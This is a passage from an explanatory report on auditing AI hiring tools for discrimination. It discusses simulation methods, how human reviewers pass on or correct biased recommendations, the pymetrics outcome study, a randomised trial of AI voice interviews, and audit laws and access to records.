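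Relevant information about individuals also helped. In a variant about placing refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education reduced segregation by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. Asking the models to be fair had less effect than giving them a bonus for variety. The bonus was one point for the first hire from a village in a type of job, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. With it, nearly all models produced less segregation than random choice or human players given the same bonus, though Gemini remained biased. If groups really differ in how well they suit particular jobs, such a bonus leads to fewer successful hires.

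Unlike this game, a deployed screener reads whole applications, and the refugee variant suggests that relevant details weaken the effect. An employer may also need months to judge a new hire, while the game revealed the result at once. Many screeners assess each application in a separate request, with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't form stereotypes this way unless someone feeds past results back to them. The game's results are a good reason to test systems that do receive such feedback, but its scores do not predict how strongly a real screener would segregate applicants.

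Learning from results can also benefit groups that employers have rarely hired. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) points out that standard algorithms favour only applicants who resemble past successful ones. An algorithm that also gives weight to learning about unfamiliar kinds of applicants can select more people from under-represented groups, even if it isn't designed to increase diversity.

### What to ask the deployer, and how to simulate the rest

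An outside researcher needs four pieces of information to turn test scores into likely decisions. If the deployer won't provide one, the researcher can simulate several plausible values.

| Information | Why it matters | What to simulate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, with the model version it applies to | A score of 7 may admit most applicants under one version and few under another | Cut-offs that admit 50, 20, 10, 5 and 2 percent |
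| Number of places and rule for ties | They determine whether applicants compete and who loses a tie | A fixed cut-off and a fixed number of places, with ties broken at random and by date |
| Applicant mix | Groups may differ in size, qualifications and the jobs they apply for | Shares from public workforce data, then higher and lower ones |
| Use of feedback | A system that learns from results may change after the test | One version without feedback and one that sees how earlier hires performed |

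For the first three, the researcher scores a large set of applications once, draws a pool with a plausible mix and applies a selection rule. Repeating the draw and selection a thousand times for each combination of cut-off, places and mix gives a range of gaps and impact ratios without further requests to the model, as long as the model scores each application separately. Applications in the pool should have randomly chosen names in a test of disparate treatment and keep their original details in a test of disparate impact.

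Testing the effect of feedback requires new requests to the model, because each decision affects the next. The researcher can simulate a hiring season in which every group has the same chance of success and results arrive after a realistic delay, then compare it with a season without feedback, repeating both many times. The researcher should measure the gap between groups within each season before averaging its size, because one group might lose out in one season and another in the next, and opposite gaps could cancel out in an average across seasons.

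Whether a simulated range of outcomes is acceptable also depends on the threshold. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) calculated impact ratios for a model called GritLM across many scenarios and found an average of 0.763. This average fails the four-fifths rule, but most of the same outcomes would pass an alternative threshold of two-thirds, which is based on statistical significance.

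A range can also show which missing fact matters most. In the example with a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, the impact ratio falls below 0.8 only when the employer selects less than about 4 percent of group A. A researcher who cannot get the exact cut-off could still ask the deployer whether it selects more or less than that share of the group.

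## Studying the people who act on the output

Researchers who calculate selection rates from a model's scores assume that someone follows every score. In many companies, however, a person reviews the application first. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80 percent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. That reviewer may pass on the model's bias, correct it or add to it.

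*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, asks whether reviewers decide differently about the same applicant when the algorithm's score changes. The researcher then doesn't have to settle whether the reviewer or the algorithm is right. The same idea gives a simple measure of how much bias gets past reviewers:

pass-through = change in the gap in reviewers' choices / change in the gap in recommendations

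Suppose an employer replaces a neutral model with a biased one. The gap between two groups grows from 0 to 20 points in the recommendations and from 0 to 15 points in the reviewers' choices. Pass-through is 15 / 20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means reviewers correct all the added bias, and a value above 1 means they amplify it.

### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people pass on most of the racial bias in the AI output they act on. The study analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. The decisions covered 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

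For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two of the five résumés belonged to White men and two to men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). These four applicants were about equally qualified, and their names and memberships of student or heritage organisations signalled their race. The fifth applicant was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and showed which participants were paying attention. Participants who rejected the fifth applicant had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers counted how often White applicants were in the majority.

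Wilson and colleagues simulated the recommendations rather than taking them from a hiring tool. They based the moderate bias on how three language models had ranked résumés and made the severe bias as extreme as possible. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Simulated recommendations | Recommendations favouring White applicants (%) | Participants who chose mostly White applicants (%) |
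|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74 | 75 |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100 | 90 |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26 | 25 |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0 | 9 |

Measured against neutral advice, pass-through was about 0.8 for severe bias and close to 1 for moderate bias. In low-status jobs, about 85 percent of participants followed severely biased advice. Without AI, 41 percent of participants chose mostly White applicants for these jobs, not significantly different from the 54 percent who did so with neutral advice.

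The figure of 90 percent doesn't mean that White applicants took 90 percent of the places. If nine in ten participants choose two White applicants and one other, and the tenth does the reverse, then

White selection rate = (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) / 2 = 95 percent

other group's selection rate = (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 2 = 55 percent

The impact ratio is 0.58. It could not have fallen below 0.5, even if every participant had obeyed.

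The trial without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected it. But the neutral trial came at a random point among the others and gave almost the same baseline for high-status jobs. A more serious limitation is that the four qualified applicants were equally good, so people could follow the advice without rejecting a better applicant. People who let a recommendation break a tie might still refuse to reject a clearly stronger applicant. The result is most relevant when applicants are similarly qualified, as many are near a cut-off.

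Wilson and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the effect. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. In high-status jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic applicants was about 13 percent higher than that of participants who took the test afterwards, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The significant interaction was between the test's timing and the job's status, so the test may have made choices less stereotyped without making people more independent of the AI.

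People's opinion of the AI also mattered, but its effect depended on whether the bias matched common stereotypes. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4 percent on average when it matched stereotypes, but by 49 percent when it went against them. Wilson told the University of Washington that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept" it. In these data, bias seems to be obvious mainly when it is familiar. This analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions only after making their choices.

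### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), professional recruiters seem to have softened a bias. The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 suitable people about each job. They made about 1.35 million contacts during the study period. Since 2023, an AI recommender has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can consult or skip.

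Kaya and Bogers measure gender bias with a form of the impact ratio, dividing the share of women's CVs selected by the share of men's. The next table gives monthly averages. For each job, the AI's "top candidates" are the highest-ranked people on its list, equal in number to the people the recruiter contacted.

| Stage | AI alone, all jobs | Recruiters alone | Recruiters who consulted the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
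| AI's 100 candidates | 0.642 | – | 0.659 |
| AI's top candidates | 0.699 | – | 0.710 |
| Viewed by the recruiter | – | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| Clicked for details | – | 0.693 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | – | 0.813 | 0.854 |

The ratio rises at every stage, and Kaya and Bogers think this is because recruiters examine candidates more carefully as they go. Another possible explanation is that the recommender and the search engine rank women too low, so the women who still appear tend to have stronger CVs than the men next to them. A recruiter who judged only qualifications would then contact more of the women.

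The recruiters who consulted the AI found candidates in two ways. Among people they contacted from the AI's list, the ratio was 0.791, slightly worse than for recruiters alone. Among those they found afterwards by searching manually, it was 0.876. For the two to average 0.854, only about a quarter of the contacts can have come from the list:

0.26 × 0.791 + 0.74 × 0.876 ≈ 0.854

The best result in the study therefore comes mostly from recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then chose other people.

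### Did consulting the AI help?

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiters and AI is "more than the sum of its parts", but recruiters chose when to consult the AI. They consulted it for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695, and their choice often depended on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. If they skipped it more often for jobs in male-dominated fields, recruiters alone would have a lower ratio whatever the AI contributed.

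The published figures allow a rough check, because the AI produced a list for every job, including those where nobody looked at it. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.699 across all jobs and 0.710 where recruiters consulted it, so for the skipped jobs it must have been about

(58,765 × 0.699 − 37,070 × 0.710) / 21,695 ≈ 0.68

The jobs for which recruiters skipped the AI's list already had a lower ratio among the AI's top candidates (0.68, compared with 0.710) before any recruiter made a choice. Recruiters then raised the ratio by a factor of about 1.20 in both groups, to 0.813 when they skipped the list and 0.854 when they consulted it. Most of the advantage of consulting the AI could therefore come from the kinds of jobs involved. This check is approximate because it treats monthly averages as totals and uses the AI's list to represent the mix of jobs. Kaya and Bogers report an advantage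 of 0.063, but the averages in their table differ by only 0.041.

The finding that recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the AI's top candidates is more secure, because it holds with and without the list. It still doesn't establish that recruiters treated women and men equally. The ratio compares contacts with all CVs online, regardless of occupation or qualifications, so a month with many openings for electricians would lower it even if every recruiter were fair. Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios within occupational categories, which reduces this problem. Men were over-represented among contacts in about 85 percent of the 87 categories. One such category was childcare, where women had 64 percent of the CVs but the ratio was 0.73.

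Several other features limit what the study says about language-model hiring tools:

- Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results. Recruiters could hardly have balanced their lists on purpose, unless they picked up other clues from the CVs.
- About 41 percent of CVs stated the person's gender. The researchers inferred it from first names for another 36 percent and could not determine it for the rest. The trends were the same when they used only stated gender.
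- The recommender scores how well a CV matches a job advertisement. It is not a chatbot, and it doesn't give reasons that might persuade a recruiter.
- Jobindex does not know who got the jobs. Of the people contacted, 71 percent never replied.

### Reviewers with preferences of their own

Professionals don't always correct a biased AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. One group had no AI, another had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to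 discriminate.

The professionals relied on both AIs equally but weakly. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Yet this was enough to change which gender they favoured. Without AI they favoured women, with the AI that ignored gender this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. An employer therefore can't assume that reviewers who often disagree with a model will cancel out its bias.

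The professionals' own preferences affected their choices equally in all three groups. In interviews, some said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab concludes in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

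Reviewers can also create a gap where the model has none. Suppose a model approves 30 percent of Black and White applicants alike, and recruiters then rescue 20 percent of the rejected White applicants but only 10 percent of the rejected Black ones. The final rates are

White: 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 44 percent

Black: 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 37 percent

A matched-pair test of the model would find no gap, but the process has a gap of 7 points. Some evidence of this comes from the courts, where judges often override algorithms that estimate the risk of reoffending. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race predicted how judges departed from the algorithm's sentencing advice, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. This is a correlation, and judges may have information about a case that the algorithm lacks.

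### Separating the explanations

Reviewers passed on bias in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, while those in the Jobindex study reduced it. The two studies differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show why the results differed. For each difference, the last column of the table lists something a researcher could vary.

| Factor | Wilson and colleagues | Kaya and Bogers | Versions to compare |
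|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | People recruited online | Professional recruiters | Both kinds of people on the same task |
| Stakes | Fixed payment | Part of their job | Fixed payment, or payment based on how well the chosen person performs |
| Time | Four minutes for five résumés | Depends on workload | Four minutes, or no limit |
| Visible identity | Names and memberships | Hidden in search results | Names shown, or hidden |
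| Strength of bias | Moderate, or one group every time | Ratio of about 0.7 | Mild, or severe |
| Cost of following the AI | None, because applicants were equal | Real differences between candidates | Equal applicants, or a weaker one whom the AI prefers |

The professionals in Italy and Germany relied on AI much less than Wilson and colleagues' lay participants did. Expertise may explain this, although an exploratory analysis found that hiring experience made no difference among Wilson and colleagues' participants. The professionals also had a different task and knew which characteristics their AI used, which could also explain the gap.

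Higher stakes may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply corrections themselves, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The task concerned greenhouse gas emissions, so the findings may not carry over to judgments about people. They still suggest making it equally easy to agree or disagree with the AI in a hiring experiment, and measuring participants' attitudes to AI beforehand.

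Hiding applicants' identities probably does not explain the Jobindex result on its own. A recruiter who can't see an applicant's gender will find it harder to notice that the AI favours men, so hiding names should make a bias more likely to affect the recruiter's decisions.

The retail chain from the earlier examples could test all six factors in one experiment, using past applications with names assigned at random. Each reviewer would see neutral, mildly biased and severely biased ratings in random order, and a separate group would see no ratings. Expertise is the only factor that can't be randomly assigned, so a difference between recruiters and lay people could reflect age or education instead.

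With three levels of bias and two versions of each other factor, there are 3 × 2⁵, or 96, combinations. This sounds unmanageable, but no single combination needs a precise result, because every decision helps to estimate the effect of every factor. Suppose severe bias moves the recommendations by 50 points, as it did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, and the chain wants to detect a drop in pass-through from 0.8 to 0.6 when reviewers have no time limit. That is a difference of 10 points in their choices. With 80 percent power and choices split about evenly, it takes

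4 × 7.84 × (4 × 0.25) / 0.1² ≈ 3,100 decisions

under neutral and severely biased ratings, or about 4,700 with mild bias included. If each reviewer makes 12 decisions, the chain needs at least 400 reviewers, and probably more, because one person's decisions resemble each other. Few chains employ that many recruiters, so most of the professionals would have to come from outside, as they did in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues.

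*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, also recommends comparing predictions with and without a rationale, and recording how long reviewers take and how often they correct the system. The chain should also break down corrections by group, since the 7-point gap in the invented example came entirely from unequal corrections.

Giving recruiters deliberately biased ratings of real applicants would harm people, so experiments that do this have to stay in the laboratory. In live hiring, the chain can randomly choose the jobs for which recruiters see ratings. Jobindex could do the same with its list of candidates, which would remove the self-selection that makes its current figures hard to interpret.

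Such an experiment would still miss any influence AI has before the rating. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI was helping to define job requirements, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise conversations with candidates. The study did not measure how this changed who was hired. If the chain's recruiters use AI in these ways, hiding the rating does not give a human-only comparison, because they may still be judging applicants by criteria that a model helped write.

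## Measuring outcomes in systems already in use

An employer's records show what happened to real applicants after the combined effects of the model, the cut-off and the recruiters. Researchers can use these records to find disparate impact, but they learn less about its causes because real applicants differ in many ways at once.

### Four million applications to one vendor

In the largest study of this kind, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics, a hiring-assessment company, screened all the applicants.

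Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so an employer was unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

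When all positions are pooled, 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants were recommended. The impact ratio is therefore 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

The researchers then examined each position separately. They flagged a position for adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference from the most selected group was statistically significant. They also corrected for the number of tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent. The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82.

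| Result | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 | 47 of 883 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions (%) | 25.9 | 14.7 |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one (%) | 30.7 | 18.5 |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

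Gender gaps were much rarer. Seventeen positions had adverse impact on women and one had it on men.

The 25.9 percent figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with a large gap, not the share of Black applicants whom the models wrongly rejected. Many of those applications still succeeded. The 11,513 missing recommendations amount to about 7.5 percent of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the 26 percent as a share of applicants instead of applications.

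### How pooling hides a gap

This invented example has the same pooled ratio as the real data.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 450 of 750 (60%) | 450 of 750 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Financial analyst | 90 of 250 (36%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.90 |

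Combining results from the two jobs understates the gap in the finance job. Treating warehouse workers equally does not help a Black applicant who wants to be a financial analyst.

Stanford HAI describes a different mechanism, in which a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so that the two gaps cancel out. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026) with the researchers, Bana says this is roughly the pattern they found. The published figures fit dilution better. In the 82 flagged positions, the shortfall for Black applicants was 11,513 out of 39,986 applications, or 29 percentage points. Spread over all their applications, that is

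0.26 × 29 ≈ 7.5 points

which is not far from the pooled gap of 5.8 points. Some cancelling may explain the rest, but large gaps in the other direction were rare, since only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact on White applicants. The calculation is rough because the shortfall compares Black applicants with the most selected group in each position, which was not always White applicants.

Pooling can also mislead when groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 80 percent of White and 76 percent of Black applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40 percent of White and 28 percent of Black applicants for finance jobs. If four-fifths of Black applicants apply for warehouse jobs, four-fifths of White applicants apply for finance jobs, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled rates are 66 percent for Black applicants and 48 percent for White applicants. The tool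 seems to favour Black applicants, although it recommends them less often for both jobs. With the opposite mix of applications, pooling can show a gap between the groups even when there is none for either job.

Analyzing each position separately makes the estimates less precise. On average, a position had about 89 applications from people who reported being Black and 365 from people who reported being White. With samples of that size, the impact ratio would have to be about 0.72 or lower for the test to have at least an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference, even before the correction for multiple tests. The study probably missed many positions with ratios between 0.72 and 0.8.

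The four-fifths rule also creates a bias in the other direction, because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and one group will do best by luck even if a tool treats all of them alike. Averaged over positions, the impact ratio was 0.84 for Black applicants, but even White applicants, who had the highest pooled rate, averaged only 0.96. Requiring statistical significance removes most of these chance gaps from the count of flagged positions, but not from the averages.

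An employer with few applicants per position can pool applicants for the same type of job if the positions use the same model and cut-off. The retail chain from the earlier examples could pool shop assistant applicants across its stores, but should keep trainee manager applicants separate.

### Rejected by every employer

The same records show what Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection, in which a person applies to several positions and the vendor's models recommend rejection from all of them. No single employer's audit would find this harm.

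Suppose two employers each reject 40 percent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 16 percent of the people who apply to both are rejected by both (0.4 × 0.4). If both employers use the same model and the same score, 40 percent are. Each employer's rejection rate and callback gap are the same in both cases.

Pymetrics falls between these extremes. The company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so a second application is often judged on the same results as the first. Employers usually had their own models, but 42 models served more than one company. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. The researchers used a more precise baseline, based on the rejection rate of each position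 a person applied to, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 21 people, received no recommendation.

When the researchers made the same comparison for the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, the rate of systemic rejection matched the baseline. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised screening.

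This comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant may fail everywhere even if every employer uses a different tool and judges carefully. Some of the excess at pymetrics could come from such differences, and the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Isolating the effect of sharing a vendor would require following the same real applicants through employers that use different vendors.

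The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 of them. The least successful applicant passed 52 models. But people don't apply to every position, so the researchers limited the simulation to positions that shared applicants with those a person had actually chosen. It then took 25 applications for the chance of systemic rejection to fall below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

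That simulation resembles log replay, and it worked because a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same input. Products built on language models may give different scores for the same input. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) examined two AI recruitment platforms and found that identical CVs could get different scores on different attempts. A researcher studying such a product would have to score each application several times to avoid mistaking some of the noise for independence between employers.

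### What the pymetrics records leave open

The pymetrics models receive no names as input, so their adverse impact is good evidence that removing identity cues does not guarantee equal outcomes. They are not language models, however, and the study does not estimate the size of the gaps in tools that read résumés.

The paper also doesn't explain the gaps. Bana told Smith, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." She suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she points out that someone at the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse, which is another plausible explanation.

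Being recommended is also different from being hired, and the researchers don't know whom the employers interviewed or hired. Some employers saw finer categories than "recommend" and "do not recommend". The researchers also don't know how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

The vendor has not publicly responded to the findings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, and Marketplace could not reach pymetrics. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published their own analysis, which pooled all positions and found no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. The two research teams therefore agree on the pooled figures but disagree on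 whether those are the right ones to use.

### An experiment on 70,000 applications

An employer can measure a tool's effects by randomly choosing which applicants encounter it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) did this in *Voice AI in Firms*, studying interviews for customer-service jobs in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for large American and European firms. Of 70,884 applications in the spring of 2025, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose. The AI said at the start that it was not human. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to offer a job.

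| Outcome (% of all applications assigned) | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70 | 9.73 |
| Started the job | 5.63 | 6.62 |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62 | 5.42 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The AI covered more topics per interview, which may have given recruiters more useful information. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

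The group that had a choice shows why random assignment matters. Of those who chose, 78 percent picked the AI, and they scored lower on the language and analytical tests than those who picked a human. If the company had let everyone choose and then compared results, the AI group would have had weaker applicants from the start. The Jobindex figures have the same selection problem.

Random assignment does not show which part of the change made the difference. Recruiters evaluated both their own interviews and the AI's, and they knew which were which. They gave AI-led interviews higher scores but relied on those scores less when making offers. The study therefore measures the effect of the whole arrangement, including the recruiters' reactions to it. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest, since Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

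#### What the experiment measured about discrimination

The evidence on discrimination comes from a survey in which applicants could say whether they felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender. In the AI group, 3.30 percent reported such discrimination, compared with 5.98 percent in the human group, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* (2026) takes this as a sign that the AI avoided some of the biases found in other studies.

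Only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey, and just 22 people in the human group reported discrimination. The question measured how applicants felt, which matters but is not the same as how recruiters treated them. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* therefore goes too far when it states that there was no evidence of discrimination by the human recruiters.

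A direct test would compare the gender gap in offers under the two kinds of interview. Jabarian and Henkel had each applicant's gender, but they do not report this comparison in their main results. Even their experiment would give a fairly imprecise answer. If 60 percent of applicants in each group were women, as in the whole sample, and about 9 percent received offers, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the gender gap only if the change were at least about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the AI's overall effect on offers.

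Such a comparison would show how much of a gap the tool causes. Suppose the retail chain finds a gap of 16 points between White and Black applicants. If it randomly switches the screening tool off for half of its openings and the gap there is 10 points, the tool accounts for 6 of the 16. An outcome audit alone could not separate the tool's effect from the effects of recruiters or differences between applicants.

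In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) used another field experiment to study recorded interviews and AI assessment. They report that several cognitive biases affected the human recruiters' assessments but not the AI's.

### Getting the records

OpenAI can study its own logs, but outside researchers need a company's permission. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* prints the full agreement with pymetrics, which is a useful model for researchers negotiating with a vendor. Pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could demand the removal of confidential information, but it could not veto the findings. It could also start fixing any problem before publication and have the paper mention that it had done so.

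Other terms were less favourable. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and it was due to end on 31 December 2025 in any case. The researchers could not pass the data on and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement ending. They have published their code, but nobody else can check the results without a new agreement with the vendor. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They recommend a legal right of access like the one that the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers who study very large online platforms.

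#### Missing information about race

Access to records is not enough to measure racial disparities if the records don't include race. About 60 percent of applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported their race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers therefore expect that they undercounted the affected people and positions. They are probably right, but the impact ratios could be wrong in either direction if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

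Some analysts fill the gap by estimating race from surnames and neighbourhoods. Bommasani and colleagues had no names to work with and did not try. Estimates of this kind tend to make gaps look smaller, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool recommends 45 percent of Black and 60 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The estimates are good but imperfect: 20 percent of the people labelled Black are White, and 5 percent of those labelled White are Black. The analyst then sees

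labelled Black: 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60 = 48 percent

labelled White: 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 45 ≈ 59 percent

The ratio is now 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. An analyst can correct for this by asking a random sample of applicants for their race and measuring how often the labels are wrong. Asking every applicant, with a clear promise that recruiters will not see the answer, is better.

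#### Audit laws and lawsuits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the consultancy BABL AI audits its assessment every year to comply. The results are published as impact ratios, which anyone can read without an agreement with the vendor. But the city's guidance lets vendors supply data from several employers, and its worked example seems to merge all positions. A vendor could therefore publish a ratio of 0.90 while a tenth of its positions have adverse impact. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites research showing that employers have considerable discretion over whether the law applies to them, which limits the law's effect. Readers of these audits should ask for the ratio in each position, the number of applicants it is based on, and the share of applicants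 whose race is unknown.

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of these systems to manage risks, document the system and monitor how it performs after sale, and requires employers that use one to keep its logs. Providers may also process data on race to detect bias, under strict conditions. When *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* appeared in May 2026, these duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed a delay, so the date may have changed. Regulators can inspect the records that these duties create, but outside researchers are not given a right to see them.

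A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not share voluntarily. In the United States, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Job applicants are suing the software company Workday, alleging that its hiring tools discriminated against them, and HR Dive described the case as ongoing in spring 2026. Discovery in such a case could cover applicants' scores, cut-offs and model versions from many employers. But courts often keep this material confidential, and lawyers ask for what supports or defeats a legal claim, which may not be what a researcher needs. Most of what becomes public is expert reports and court rulings.

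### From a gap in the records to its cause

Live records are useful for finding a gap, and controlled prompts can then test an explanation for it. The following example shows how the retail chain could use both, and all its figures are invented.

First, it calculates impact ratios for each type of job and each stage of hiring. When each stage uses only the people who passed the previous one, the overall ratio is the product of the ratios at the separate stages. Suppose shop assistants and drivers have ratios above 0.9 at every stage. For trainee managers, the ratio is 0.68 for getting a rating of 7 or higher, 1.00 for receiving a call after such a rating and 0.97 for getting the job after a call, so the overall ratio is

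0.68 × 1.00 × 0.97 ≈ 0.66

Almost all of the gap arises at the rating stage, so it makes sense to test the model. If the low ratio had been at the call stage, prompting the model would have been a waste of time, and the chain should have studied its recruiters instead.

The chain should confirm the gap in a new batch of applications before looking for a cause. If it compares twenty types of job, part of the widest gap is probably due to chance.

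Next, it reruns the real trainee-manager applications through the tool, changing one thing at a time.

| Version of the applications | Black applicants rated 7 or higher (%) | White applicants rated 7 or higher (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 34 | 50 | 16 |
| With names assigned at random | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| With random names and without breaks in employment | 44 | 51 | 7 |

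Here the names account for 1 point and the breaks in employment for 8. A matched-pair test with names would have found little wrong with the tool, and the records alone would not have identified employment breaks as a cause. The remaining 7 points could come from qualifications, other cues such as addresses, or the way people describe their work. Further changes can test these explanations one by one. The effects may depend on each other, so researchers should also run the chain in a different order.

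This experiment shows what the model responds to, but not whether the response is justified. If employment breaks do not predict how well trainee managers perform, the chain can instruct the tool to ignore them. To find out whether they do, the chain needs to know how people with breaks perform in the job, but its records cover only those it hired. In Smith's *Q&A*, Bana recommends letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage regardless of their score and seeing how they fare. For example, the chain could call one in twenty of the applicants the tool rates below 7. Over time, this would show whether the tool rejects good applicants, and whether it does so more often in one group.

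The same method works for systems that do not read text. With pymetrics, a researcher could take stored applicant data, give every applicant the same result in the balloon game, recalculate the scores and see whether the racial gap shrinks. That would directly test Bana's suspicion about risk tolerance.

#### Checking again after an update

A new model version can undo a correction or create a new gap, and the chain should not rely on live records alone to notice. Suppose half of all applicants advance and an update widens the gap by 10 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, the chain needs about

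7.84 × (4 × 0.25) / 0.1² ≈ 780

applications from each group before the update and as many afterwards. For trainee managers, that could take years.

Running stored applications through both versions is faster, since paired comparisons need less data. If the update changes the verdict on 20 percent of applications, the chain needs only about

7.84 × (0.2 + 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 310

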